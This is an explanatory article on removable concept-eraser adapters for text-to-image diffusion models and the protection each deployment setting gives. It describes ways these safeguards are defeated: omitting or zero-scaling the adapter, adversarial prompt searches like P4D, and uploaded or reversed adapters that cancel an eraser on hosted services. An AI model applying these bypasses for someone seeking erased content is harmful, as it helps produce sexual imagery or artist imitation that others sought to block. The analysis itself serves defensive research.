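# What a removable concept eraser protects against when users choose an image generator's adapters

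## How an erasure adapter attaches to an image generator

A text-to-image generator is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the trained model can imitate much of what they contain, including the styles of particular painters, the faces of real people, and sexual or violent material. Concept erasure methods stop a trained model from producing one chosen thing while leaving its other abilities alone. Developers could instead filter the images and train again, but that takes a great deal of computing and, as *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) points out, can still leave the unwanted concept partly in place.

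Some methods of erasing a concept change the weights of the original image generator, called the base model. Others leave those weights unchanged and add a small file of extra weights. This file, called an erasure adapter or eraser, suppresses the concept only while it is loaded with the base model. How it attaches depends on how the base model generates images.

### From noise to a picture

Most open image generators are diffusion models. The Stable Diffusion family, on which researchers have tested most erasers, follows a design by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Their model works on a latent, a compressed version of the image that takes up far fewer numbers than the pixels do. During training, an encoder compresses an image into a latent and the software adds a known amount of random noise. The main network receives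 the noisy latent, the caption, and a step number t that marks how much noise there is, and it outputs an estimate of that noise. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to shrink the average squared error:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, θ stands for all the weights, z_t is the noisy latent, y is the caption, and τ is a text encoder that converts words into vectors.

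Generation reverses the process. The software starts with a latent of pure noise. At each step, it uses the network to estimate the noise, given the user's prompt, and removes part of it. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) lists the recommended number of steps as 28 for SD3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX Dev, two prominent open models. After the last step, a decoder converts the clean latent into pixels.

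The prompt enters at every step, through what are called cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion these sit at four levels of detail, on grids from 64 cells a side down to 8, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes. Each layer computes three sets of vectors:

Q = W_Q · φ(z_t), K = W_K · τ(y), V = W_V · τ(y)

The network computes the queries Q from φ, its internal description of the half-finished picture, and the keys K and values V from the prompt. The more closely the query at a spot in the picture matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the layer adds there. This is how a prompt that names Van Gogh changes the picture.

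W_Q, W_K and W_V are weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. The network has many such matrices, in its attention layers and elsewhere. Its ability to imitate a painter is spread across them rather than stored in any single number, so changing enough of them in the right way changes what the model can paint.

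One more piece of the machinery matters for erasure. At each step the software usually runs the network twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(∅) + ω · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

This is classifier-free guidance, and ω is the guidance strength, often between 3 and 8. The difference in the brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image. The newer generators FLUX and SD3.5 predict a velocity along a straight path from noise to image instead of predicting the noise. FLUX Dev also takes ω as an input, so it needs only one run per step. Ziv and Sharif caution that most erasers were developed for the older Stable Diffusion 1.x models and may not work as well on newer ones. The newer models still consist of weight matrices, so an adapter attaches to them by the same arithmetic.

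### LoRA and the scale

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes the effect of a weight matrix without rewriting it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and makers of image models took it up. Let W be a matrix with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W frozen and adjusts two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number, sometimes 1 or 2. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be summed:

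W' = W + s·BA

If W is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, it holds a million numbers, while B and A at rank 1 together hold two thousand. For GPT-3, a language model whose weights took up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues produced adapters of about 35 megabytes. They start B at zero so that the adapter has no effect when training begins, and they note that anyone who has added BA to W can recover W by subtracting BA.

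The number s is the scale. (Adapters usually also have a fixed multiplier, which Hu and colleagues write as α/r, and the scale is applied in addition to it.) In *LoRA*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's Diffusers library, a scale of 0 means the base model alone and a scale of 1 means the full adapter. Values in between apply part of the change. The scale can also vary while a single picture is being generated, and in one example on that page it starts at 1.5 and ends at 0.2. A negative scale subtracts the change. Merging adds the change to W permanently and saves the result as a single file.

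Most LoRA files on the web add something, such as a drawing style or a character. An eraser is the same kind of file, but it is trained to remove a concept.

### The Semi-Permeable Membrane

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2024, built what is probably the clearest case of a removable eraser. They call it a Semi-Permeable Membrane, or SPM, because it should block one concept and let the others through. At each layer to which it attaches, it changes the computation y = Wx to

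y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

The regulator v_reg is a vector as long as the input x. Their dot product is a single number that measures how strongly the input contains the pattern that training tied to the unwanted concept. The erasing signal v_sig is a vector as long as the output, and the layer adds it to the output in proportion to that number. This is a rank-1 LoRA with v_sig as B and v_reg, transposed, as A. Lyu and colleagues also tried ranks of 2, 4 and 8 when erasing Mickey Mouse and saw no consistent gain. The vectors add about 0.05% to the size of the model.

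Training needs no pictures, because the base model serves as its own teacher. The developer names a target concept, say "Van Gogh", and a surrogate, which is what the model should fall back on when someone asks for the target. In nearly all their experiments Lyu and colleagues used the empty prompt as the surrogate. The erasing loss is the squared distance between what the model predicts for the target with the eraser attached and the following goal, which the base model computes alone:

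goal = ε(surrogate) − η · (ε(target) − ε(surrogate))

If η were 0, the goal would be the surrogate. A positive η moves the goal past the surrogate, away from the target. Suppose the surrogate is the empty prompt, and one entry of the base model's noise estimate is 0.3 for the empty prompt and 0.8 for "Van Gogh". At η = 1, the usual setting, the goal is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With this surrogate, the goal is the guidance formula with ω replaced by −η, so the eraser in effect trains the model to steer away from Van Gogh when someone types his name. Lyu and colleagues took this idea from Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an earlier method that fine-tunes the base model's own weights, and many later erasers also use it.

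A loss of this kind, on its own, does a lot of collateral damage, since the cheapest way to suppress one cartoon character may be to spoil all of them. The anchoring loss is there to prevent this. It samples other points c from the text encoder's space of meanings and penalises any difference between the predictions with and without the eraser:

L_anc = E ‖ε(c, eraser attached) − ε(c, base model alone)‖²

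Points far from the target are sampled more often, with the probability of choosing a point c proportional to (1 − |cos(c, target)|)^α, where cos measures how closely two encodings align. Close synonyms are therefore rarely sampled and can still be erased, so an eraser for "Mickey" also removes "Mickey Mouse". The total loss is L_era + λ·L_anc, with λ set to 1,000 in most experiments.

The third component works at generation time. When several erasers are attached at once their effects begin to mix, so Lyu and colleagues multiply each by a gate γ, which depends on the prompt p:

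y = Wx + Σ γ(p) · (v_reg · x) v_sig

The sum runs over the attached erasers, each with its own gate and its own two vectors. The gate's value is the larger of two scores. The first is the similarity between the whole prompt and the concept's name, according to the text encoder, and the second is the share of the name's word-pieces that occur in the prompt. The second score catches prompts that name the concept but are mostly about other things. A prompt for a swirling night sky over a village in the style of Van Gogh scores only 0.46 on similarity, but it contains every piece of the name, so the gate opens fully, to 1. A prompt that describes the brushwork without naming the painter would get only the similarity score. For artistic styles, the paper recommends doubling the gate's value. The gate is thus a scale set afresh for each prompt by a rule in the image-generation software, separate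 from the two vectors.

An eraser for Van Gogh's style, attached to Stable Diffusion 1.4, did well on two measures reported by Lyu and colleagues. The CLIP score measures how closely a picture matches a description, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) here measures how far a set of pictures has drifted from what the base model produced. The eraser lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh's style from 74.01 to 51.80, about as far as ESD did (50.64). Pictures in Picasso's style drifted much less than under ESD, with an FID of 35.39 against 94.88.

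The results for cartoon characters are more mixed. Without anchoring or the gate, an eraser for Mickey lowered his score from 71.94 to 45.68, but pictures of Snoopy drifted by 103.50 and even pictures of a "legislator" by 60.61. With both protections, those drifts shrank to 31.28 and 10.67, but Mickey's score rose back to 63.04. Lyu and colleagues argue that the character is already gone by this point, and that any further fall in the score reflects changes to backgrounds and other parts of the image. Their sample pictures fit that reading, though samples are weaker evidence than the drift figures. The evidence that the SPM spares other concepts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it removes every target completely.

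Attaching an SPM leaves the base model's weights unchanged, and most of the SPM's practical appeal follows from that. The file is small enough to share easily. Someone who trains an eraser on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can attach it without retraining to version 1.5, or to popular community derivatives such as Realistic Vision, and combine it with other erasers. For twenty concepts on five models, with sixty prompts each, Lyu and colleagues put the total time at 24.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 70.25 hours for ESD. Each attached eraser adds about 0.15 seconds to the generation of a picture that otherwise takes three seconds, so twenty of them double the time. A user could have reason to remove them for speed alone, even with no interest in what they block.

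Among the failures that Lyu and colleagues list is a nudity eraser that did not work at the normal scale when they moved it to a community model, so they had to raise the scale to 2. A scale of 1 applies the adapter fully but does not guarantee that the concept is gone.

### A single layer in numbers

A very small case makes the role of the scale visible. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let the first entry of the input stand for "Van Gogh style" and the second for everything else in the picture. Let

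W = diag(2, 1), v_reg = (1, 0), v_sig = (−1.8, 0), x = (1, 1)

The notation diag(2, 1) means that the layer doubles the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, so the base layer alone gives Wx = (2, 1). The eraser computes v_reg · x = 1, which means the style is present. It then adds 1 × (−1.8, 0) = (−1.8, 0), multiplied by the current scale.

| Scale | Eraser's contribution | Output of the layer |
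|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.8, 0) | (0.2, 1) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

At scale 1, only a tenth of the style signal remains and the rest of the picture is unchanged. At scale 0, the layer produces its original output. An input with no Van Gogh in it, (0, 1), comes out as (0, 1) at either scale, which is what the anchoring loss is meant to produce. The gate multiplies the eraser's contribution to the layer's output. If the gate relied on overall similarity alone, it would multiply that contribution by 0.46 for the night-sky prompt, leaving the style entry at about 1.17, more than half its original strength.

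The example covers only one layer. A real generator has many layers with nonlinear operations between them, and it runs dozens of times for each picture, so an output of 0.2 in one layer does not mean the painting will be one-tenth Van Gogh.

### Other erasers, and the ones in ordinary tools

Later designs also attach a light module to a frozen base model, but they build the module differently. Huang and colleagues place a small eraser after each cross-attention layer, amounting to 0.37% of the main network's parameters, and train it against prompts optimised to bring the concept back. Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a gate that opens only for the target concepts, and confine the erasure to the region of the image where the concept appears. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) criticises fixed adapters for averaging over the different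 forms of a broad concept, and adjusts the update to the prompt instead. For the newer single-stream transformers, which process text and image together, *Z-Erase* (2026) trains a separate LoRA for each concept and combines them afterwards.

Users of ordinary image software are more likely to encounter erasers as standard LoRA files. In June 2023, the hobbyist developer p1atdev (2023) adapted the ESD method into *LECO* ("Low-rank adaptation for Erasing COncepts"), a tool that trains such files. LECO needs no images, only a few words naming the concept, and it can run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The ready-made files include a Van Gogh eraser for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which loads in AUTOMATIC1111, a popular interface for running the model at home. p1atdev demonstrated its effect by posting images made from the same prompts at weights of −1, 0 and 1.

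A standard LoRA file of this sort has no gate, and its effect depends on the scale, which is an ordinary setting. In ComfyUI, another popular interface, the field is called strength, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. The Diffusers library has commands to set the scale, switch adapters off, and unload them. Developers wrote these controls with drawing styles in mind, and the controls work the same way on an eraser.

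The same Van Gogh eraser, attached to the same base model, can thus give (0.2, 1) on one machine and (2, 1) on another. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can fix the scale at 1 for every request. Someone who has downloaded the model and the eraser can choose any scale, or not load the eraser. Judging how good an eraser is therefore requires first knowing who sets its scale.

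## Open weights: when the user leaves the eraser out

With open weights, the person who runs the model sets the eraser's scale, s, and can leave the eraser out entirely, which is equivalent to setting s = 0. The LoRA formula W' = W + s·BA then becomes W' = W, which is exactly the base model. Every layer produces the same output as in the base model at every denoising step, so the same prompt, starting noise and settings produce the same picture. Training the eraser never changed W, so the user doesn't have to recover anything.

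Not loading the eraser file has the same result as loading it at strength 0, and takes less effort. The Diffusers documentation shows one command that loads the base model and a second that loads a LoRA, so a user can leave the eraser out by running only the first. This takes no skill, training images or extra computing. Researchers still build erasers as separate files. *ForceForget* (2026), for example, presents a LoRA eraser, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, that plugs into version 1.5 without modifying the model.

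Stable Diffusion's own safety filter is a close precedent. When Stability AI released the model's weights in August 2022, it included a licence, a user agreement and a classifier meant to block sexual images. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, conclude that these measures were no substantial barrier to misuse, because people who downloaded the system could trivially disable the classifier and usage terms are "effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model". Lyu and colleagues also criticise such safety checkers as easy to circumvent, but omitting an SPM takes even less effort. The filter came bundled with the model, so users had to disable it, whereas a separate eraser has no effect until a user loads it.

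An eraser file that users must find and load adds no friction for someone who does not want it, so a common defence of imperfect safeguards does not apply in that case. Kamachee and colleagues argue that friction reduces harm even where full prevention is impossible, which is plausible for a safeguard that is already running when the software starts.

### The 2023 case for editing the weights

The ease of disabling that filter was one of the reasons that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, gave for changing the model's weights directly. Their method, ESD, aims for a model that rarely produces the unwanted concept c. The ideal result would be

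P_new(x) ∝ P_base(x) / P_base(c | x)^η

Here P_base(x) is the probability that the base model produces picture x, P_base(c | x) is the probability that this picture shows the concept, and η is the strength of the erasure. Suppose the base model is equally likely to produce two pictures, but the first has a 0.9 probability of counting as a Van Gogh and the second has a 0.01 probability. At η = 1, the ideal edited model would produce the second picture 90 times as often as the first. Training only approximates this, in about a thousand small updates. The developer then distributes a single set of altered weights, so the user has no separate eraser file to leave out and no eraser scale to turn down.

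In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD removes concepts permanently, so that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They were more cautious in the introduction, where they wrote that such users cannot *easily* circumvent the erasure, though they also called the edited weights safe to distribute.

ESD's erasure is supposed to be permanent because it changes the model's own weights. The LECO tool uses the same training method but saves the result as a separate file, which a user can leave out.

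Later research weakened the stronger claim. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, including Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who had also worked on ESD, asked whether an edited model has lost a concept or merely avoids it. They tested two versions of ESD: ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which edits the other layers. Averaged over ten kinds of object and three art styles, a classifier recognised the concept in 3.6% of ESD-x's pictures when they simply named it, and in 65.9% when they searched for an input that would bring it back. For ESD-u, the figure rose from 1.0% to 31.8%. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) criticises existing methods for paying little attention to whether an erasure lasts when someone trains the model further.

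The claim "cannot be circumvented" was therefore too strong. But searching for such an input still takes some expertise and computing, while omitting an adapter takes neither.

Even that difference disappears if the original model is already public. Gandikota and colleagues did most of their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose unedited weights anyone could download, so nobody who wanted the original needed to attack the edited copy. Editing the weights can restrict people who run the model themselves only if the developer keeps the unedited version private. A developer who releases a separate eraser for home use cannot do that, because everyone who runs the eraser needs the base model it attaches to.

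### Online access and public checkpoints

How much leaving out the eraser matters depends on how a provider makes the model available. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes two settings. In the first, the provider runs the model online, and users can only send prompts and view the resulting images. Someone who wants forbidden content has to find wording that gets past the safeguards. In the second, the provider publishes checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights, and anyone can run them locally with full control. Xiahou and colleagues note that users can then remove external modules or use the base model without the added controls, and they class these as low-effort strategies.

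This is one reason they put the erasure into the weights. During training, they use an external module to work out how one block of the network should behave without the concept, train the block to behave that way, and then discard the module. They claim that an attacker then has to manipulate weights instead of just bypassing an add-on, which is a more modest claim than the one in ESD's abstract.

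Their measurements also illustrate why a removable eraser's good test score is no evidence of what happens when a user omits it. They requested pictures in Van Gogh's style and used a classifier to measure how often the style was absent. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast member of the Stable Diffusion family, the style was absent from 7.68% of the pictures the base model generated in four steps, 29.04% with a removable module called SAEUron attached, and 62.48% with their own edit. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAEUron scored 99.60% and their edit 91.60%, although SAEUron altered unrelated pictures far more (an FID of 218 against 71). On either model, a user who detaches SAEUron gets the base model back, which on SDXL-Turbo returns the rate to 7.68%.

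Xiahou and colleagues add that, in the public setting, the provider is not responsible for what happens when others modify the weights downstream. They state this as part of their threat model, the description of attackers that a defence has to face, and do not argue for it. It also fits poorly when a user leaves out the eraser, because that user modifies no weights and runs the base model as the provider published it. Whatever licences and laws may say about responsibility, the provider in that case chose to publish a model that could produce the concept.

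Making an erasure layer impossible to leave out would not be enough either. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) found that a fixed linear erasure layer gives no tamper resistance by itself once someone can edit the layers before it, though they tested image classifiers, not image generators.

### Who benefits from an eraser that users can omit

An eraser that users can leave out protects people who control the software and want the concept erased. It protects others only if the person in control loads it.

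| Person | Who decides whether it loads | What the eraser does for them |
|---|---|---|
| User who wants the eraser | That user | Makes unwanted pictures rarer while it is active |
| Business running the model for customers | The business | Applies to customers' requests if the business loads it every time |
| User who wants the erased content | That user | Puts nothing in their way |
| Artist or depicted person | Someone else | Helps only on machines whose operators load it |

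The first user can benefit substantially, because models produce unwanted pictures by accident. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 benchmark prompts associated with inappropriate images, although many of the prompts do not mention anything sexual. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, or about 17%, and ESD cut that to 134, under 3%. Ordinary prompts would presumably cause fewer accidents, and an adapter might perform differently from ESD's direct edit, but the figures show that a user can need protection from a model without trying to misuse it. Xiahou and colleagues similarly note that users may imitate a copyrighted art style unintentionally.

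The danger for this user is losing the eraser without noticing. In an example in the Diffusers documentation, activating one adapter by name switches off another that was active before. Someone who loads a Van Gogh eraser and then activates a watercolour style in the same way could turn the eraser off. The user can check the library's list of active adapters, but may not be able to tell from the pictures that the eraser is off until the unwanted style appears.

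A willing user may also get a cruder eraser than the one researchers tested. Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, publishes its own version of the SPM code and warns that the gate does not operate when someone loads an SPM as an ordinary LoRA in a popular home interface. Without the gate, the eraser affects other concepts more, which gives even a user who wants the protection a reason to switch it off for some pictures.

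Both of Xiahou and colleagues' settings apply to a business that downloads a model and offers it to customers, because the business has full control over the files while its customers have only a prompt box. Lyu and colleagues had such businesses in mind when they presented SPMs as a way to follow differing laws and changing social norms by choosing erasers from a collection. The business benefits from being able to detach an eraser, and its customers cannot detach it.

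Civitai reports using SPMs to keep illegal and extreme material out of its on-site generator. This doesn't affect models that people download from the site and run at home. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), written for the child-safety organisation Thorn, records a similar division at Invoke, which offers both a hosted image generator and open-source software. Invoke reported monitoring prompts on its hosted service, though Thorn did not audit this claim.

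A business might still drop a safeguard to save money. Xiahou and colleagues timed SAEUron and two other removable safeguards on SDXL-Turbo and found that they slowed generation by between 14.4% and 125.8%. At $4 an hour for a graphics processor, they estimated the extra cost at roughly $110 to $960 per million pictures. None of the three was a LoRA eraser, which a business can merge into the model to avoid the running cost. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how much a business might save by leaving an eraser out.

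The simplest case is a user who wants the erased content and so will not load the eraser. Other add-on safeguards have the same problem. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) says the main challenge in making open-weight models safe is that the classifiers that check prompts and pictures are easy to remove. It describes changing the weights to remove a concept as the primary technique now in use, and cites numerous studies that found weaknesses in that technique.

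Artists can benefit greatly from erasure when it is active. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five genuine works by an artist and one other picture, then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for genuine works by similar artists. After ESD had erased the artist's style, the average fell to 1.12. An adapter that worked equally well would help the artist on every machine that loaded it. But people who type an artist's name into a prompt usually want that artist's style, so the people most likely to imitate the artist are the least likely to load the eraser. The artist can't load it for them or find out whether they did.

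People who appear in fake sexual images are in a worse position. Kamachee and colleagues describe how new tools let users add a private individual's likeness to Stable Diffusion from a few ordinary photographs within weeks of the model's release. An eraser for a named person can suppress only a likeness that the base model has already learned, and the base model hasn't learned the likenesses of most private individuals. A nudity eraser would be more relevant, but the person making the image decides whether to load it.

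## Hosted services: when the provider decides what loads

On a hosted service, the provider sets the eraser's scale, so it can attach the eraser to every request and give users no way to detach it. Under this arrangement, called enforced loading, the Van Gogh eraser applies even to people who don't want it, whereas a home user can ignore it.

### One request from prompt to picture

Suppose a customer asks for a harbour at night in the style of Van Gogh. A service with enforced loading could handle the request as follows:

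1. The service receives the prompt, along with any settings that its interface accepts, such as the size of the picture.
2. The provider's software decides which erasers the request needs. The simplest rule is to use all of them every time, but the software can also read the prompt and choose.
3. The software attaches those erasers to the base model, at scales that the provider has fixed.
4. The model generates the picture, and the erasers change the output of its layers at every denoising step.
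5. A classifier checks the finished picture, and the service either returns it or withholds it.

The customer cannot leave the eraser out, because the interface has no command for running the base model alone. The customer also cannot flip the eraser's sign by loading it at a negative scale, because the interface does not let customers set the scale. Both protections come from the interface, so they would disappear if the provider let customers set the eraser's scale, even with the same eraser file.

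The provider can also add an eraser for another painter and apply it to every customer's next request, whereas home users would each have to download it. But the provider can't enforce the eraser when a customer downloads a public base model and runs it elsewhere.

### What still gets through

Customers can still ask for any concept that hasn't been erased. A service with erasers for fifty painters will imitate a fifty-first as well as it did before they were added. Customers can also ask for an erased concept in words that the eraser doesn't block.

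Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens with their own eraser. They erased ten everyday objects, one at a time, and tested each eraser with 50 new descriptions of the object, some of which did not name it. The base model produced the object in 87.9% of pictures, and the eraser cut this to 17.6%, ranging from 0.7% for cats to 62.0% for automobiles. They also tried P4D, an automated attack that searches for prompts that bring an erased concept back. Under this attack, the objects appeared in 13.7% of pictures with their eraser, compared with 48.1% for models edited with ESD.

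*Gaussian Core LoRA* tests a newer adapter on broad categories of unsafe content, using attacks tailored to each erased model. Under the P4D attack, a classifier judged 91.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 unsafe without the adapter and 14.5% with it. Two other attacks on the erased model succeeded 2.0% and 10.0% of the time. On FLUX, the success rates of the three attacks ranged from 9.8% to 18.0%.

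A customer with only a prompt box would probably do worse than P4D on any single attempt, because P4D compares the model's noise estimates with those for the erased concept, and customers see only pictures. Someone could prepare prompts at home on a public base model, but Xiahou and colleagues note that prompts from a similar attack transfer poorly between generators.

A customer who keeps trying is more likely to get the erased concept, however. If each picture had an independent 2% chance of showing it, someone who requested fifty would have a 64% chance of getting at least one that did. Real attempts aren't independent, since a prompt that works once may well work again. A low leak rate per picture is therefore weak protection against a determined user unless the provider also notices repeated attempts.

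### Choosing erasers for each prompt

A large service may need erasers for hundreds of characters and artists, but using them all on every request can weaken the erasure or damage unrelated pictures. *DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) tested this with kinds of animals and objects. With five concepts erased, the SPM still let the requested target appear in 14.7% of pictures, averaged across five animals. With twenty erased, the average rose to 47.6%. ESD suppressed nearly every target with twenty concepts erased, but only 5.2% of the pictures for unrelated prompts still showed what the prompt asked for.

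DYME trains a separate LoRA eraser for each concept and attaches only those relevant to the prompt. It distinguishes the erasure scope, which is everything the provider is prepared to erase, from the erasure subset, which is what must be erased for a given request. If the scope is every Disney character and a user requests Mickey Mouse, DYME loads one eraser. If a request requires several, DYME computes a prediction with each eraser at every denoising step and averages the results.

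Erasers for similar concepts tend to interfere with each other when they work together. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how much two erasers overlap:

overlap(i, j) = ⟨ΔO_i, ΔO_j⟩ / (‖ΔO_i‖ · ‖ΔO_j‖)

Here ΔO_i is the change that eraser i makes to the output of a cross-attention layer. The overlap is 1 if two erasers push the output in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Training penalises overlap on the training prompts, and a second penalty on the weights is meant to cover other prompts. When prompts named two targets, at least one appeared in 40.0% of pictures without these penalties and in 2.0% with them. Broad targets remained difficult, and when Liu and colleagues tried to erase all the characters of the largest brands, at least one still appeared in 51.0% of pictures.

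When DYME loads no eraser, the customer gets the unmodified base model. On prompts about unrelated things, DYME's preservation score is therefore the same as the base model's, 90.52%. But the customer also gets the base model if the software wrongly classifies a prompt as needing no eraser, and in the same tests that model showed the requested animal in 94.5% to 98% of pictures.

The overall leak rate therefore depends on how often the selection goes wrong:

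leak = (1 − m) · e + m · b

In this formula, m is the share of relevant prompts for which the software fails to load the eraser, e is the leak rate with the eraser loaded, and b is the leak rate for the base model. DYME's average e for five animals was 8.5%, and the average b was 96.8%. If the software failed to load the eraser for one relevant prompt in ten, the overall leak rate would be about 17%, twice as high as with perfect selection.

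Liu and colleagues' results don't include errors of this kind. Their test prompts followed a fixed template that named the targets, which made the right erasers easy to identify. Customers write less predictably. One of Huang and colleagues' descriptions of an airplane mentions a stealth bomber and never uses the word "airplane", so a selector that looked for the concept's name would miss it. The base model might also produce the concept less reliably from the prompts a selector misses, which would reduce the effect of missing them.

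*Gaussian Core LoRA* replaces the choice between separate files with one shared adapter whose strength and direction depend on the prompt. Its developers tested it on up to fifty painters at once, including Van Gogh. The change to a layer's weights is

ΔW(z) = g(z) · B · C(z) · A

where z is a compressed numerical description of the prompt and g is a gate between 0 and 1. A and B are the usual LoRA matrices, and C is a small matrix that adjusts the direction of the erasure to the kind of prompt.

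To set the gate, the software first groups training prompts about the target into clusters. It then measures how far a new prompt lies from the nearest cluster, as a fraction r of that cluster's radius, and computes

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − r)/0.2))

A prompt halfway from the center of a cluster to its edge gets a gate value of 0.92. The value falls to 0.5 at the edge and 0.08 at one and a half times the radius. In the earlier single-layer example, a gate of 0.08 would leave the Van Gogh entry at about 1.86 out of an original 2. The customer would get the style almost unerased, even though the adapter was loaded.

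The appendix to *Gaussian Core LoRA* separates this failure from errors in the direction of the erasure:

error ≤ 2|g − Y|² · ‖C*‖² + 2g² · ‖C − C*‖²

Y is 1 if the prompt is really about the target and 0 otherwise, and C* is the ideal direction matrix. If the gate closes completely on a relevant prompt, then g = 0 and Y = 1. The second term vanishes and the first is at its largest, so a well-chosen direction can't help. The provider can widen the clusters to catch more prompts, but this also changes other pictures more. When the developers widened the radius for violent content from 90% coverage of the training prompts to 95%, the leak rate fell from 6.8% to 5.5%. Widening it to 100% didn't reduce leaks any more, and unrelated pictures drifted further from the originals.

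*HyperErase* (2026) uses a second network to generate a new eraser LoRA for each prompt. That network has to recognise the target and set the magnitude of the eraser's weights. The paper identifies setting the magnitude as a source of error when one network covers many concepts.

All three designs use the text of the prompt to choose which erasers to load. Some newer generators also accept pictures, so a customer could upload a Van Gogh painting and ask for another scene in the same style. Nothing in the text would then trigger the Van Gogh eraser. A provider that accepts pictures would need to examine them too, or keep the eraser on for every request.

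### When customers bring their own adapters

Many hosts let customers add their own LoRAs, usually for a drawing style or a character. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that on one commercial service, 77.7% of requests used no adapter, 20.7% used one, and 1.6% used several.

Several hosts give callers considerable control over these files, according to their official documentation. The caller is usually an app developer, whose own customers may see none of the settings. fal, which runs image models for other companies, accepts a list of LoRAs with each request, with a web address and a scale for each. Together AI also lets the caller set a scale for each LoRA, and says that 0.3 to 1.2 typically gives good results. Cloudflare documents a similar scale setting for a model that another company, Pruna, runs, and a field for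 the credentials for fetching private LoRAs. WaveSpeedAI's *Flux Schnell LoRA* lists a maximum of three LoRAs per request.

These companies designed the settings for adding styles, and the documentation does not describe enforced erasers. If a host wanted to enforce one while still accepting uploads, however, the two adapters would act on the same weights:

W' = W + s_e · B_e A_e + s_u · B_u A_u

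The subscript e marks the provider's eraser and u marks the user's upload. Because their changes are added together, an upload can weaken the eraser even though the user has no access to the eraser's file or scale. Attaching the eraser last makes no difference, since the order of addition doesn't matter.

In the single-layer example, the eraser reduces the Van Gogh entry from 2 to 0.2. Suppose a customer uploads an adapter trained on loosely painted landscapes, and for this input it adds 0.9 to the same entry.

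| What the service loads | Output of the layer |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | (2, 1) |
| Eraser at scale 1 | (0.2, 1) |
| Eraser at scale 1, upload at scale 1 | (1.1, 1) |
| Eraser at scale 1, upload at scale 2 | (2, 1) |

At scale 2, the upload restores the base model's output in this layer exactly. A customer could do this unintentionally, because a style that resembles the erased one may push the weights in a similar direction. A customer could also do it deliberately by uploading a copy of the eraser and reversing it, which cancels the eraser's change.

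### What the provider can restrict

The safest policy is to accept no uploads. A less drastic one is to offer a list of approved adapters that the provider has tested with its erasers. The provider should keep its own copies of the files, because the file at a web address can change after approval. Testing each adapter separately isn't quite enough, because customers may combine them. With 100 approved adapters and up to three per request, customers could make 166,750 combinations, before counting different scales. Limiting each request to one approved adapter would make thorough testing much easier.

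Limiting an adapter's scale doesn't limit its effect, because the effect depends on the scale multiplied by the weights in the file, and the file's creator chose those weights. A file with weights ten times as large has the same effect at a tenth of the scale. A useful limit would have to apply to the whole change, s_u · B_u A_u, though even a small change can matter if it points directly against the eraser.

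Inspecting uploads is difficult because their descriptions may be missing or false. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) addresses the case where a moderator has only the adapter and the base model, with no reliable labels, trigger words or training pictures. Its method tries to find a prompt that reveals what the adapter's creator mainly trained it to produce, which could expose an upload disguised as a harmless style. The method is less suited to finding an adapter that weakens an eraser as a side effect, because it sets incidental effects aside. A host could check for such adapters more directly by loading the upload and the eraser together and requesting the erased concepts.

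A platform can also alter the uploads. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAShield*, designed a method for people who share a LoRA of, say, their own face and don't want strangers to use it for degrading pictures. The owner names the concepts to block, and the platform edits the file before publishing it. The edit minimises

‖c_t(W + αΔŴ) − c(W + αΔW)‖² + η‖ΔŴ − ΔW‖²

Here ΔW is the uploaded change, ΔŴ the edited one, α the adapter's scale, c_t the encoding of the blocked concept, and c the encoding of a harmless alternative. The first part makes a request for the blocked concept produce what the harmless one would. The second part, weighted by η, keeps the edited adapter close to the original. The method also uses synonyms from a language model and small disturbances to the weights during editing, so that the block covers more than one exact word.

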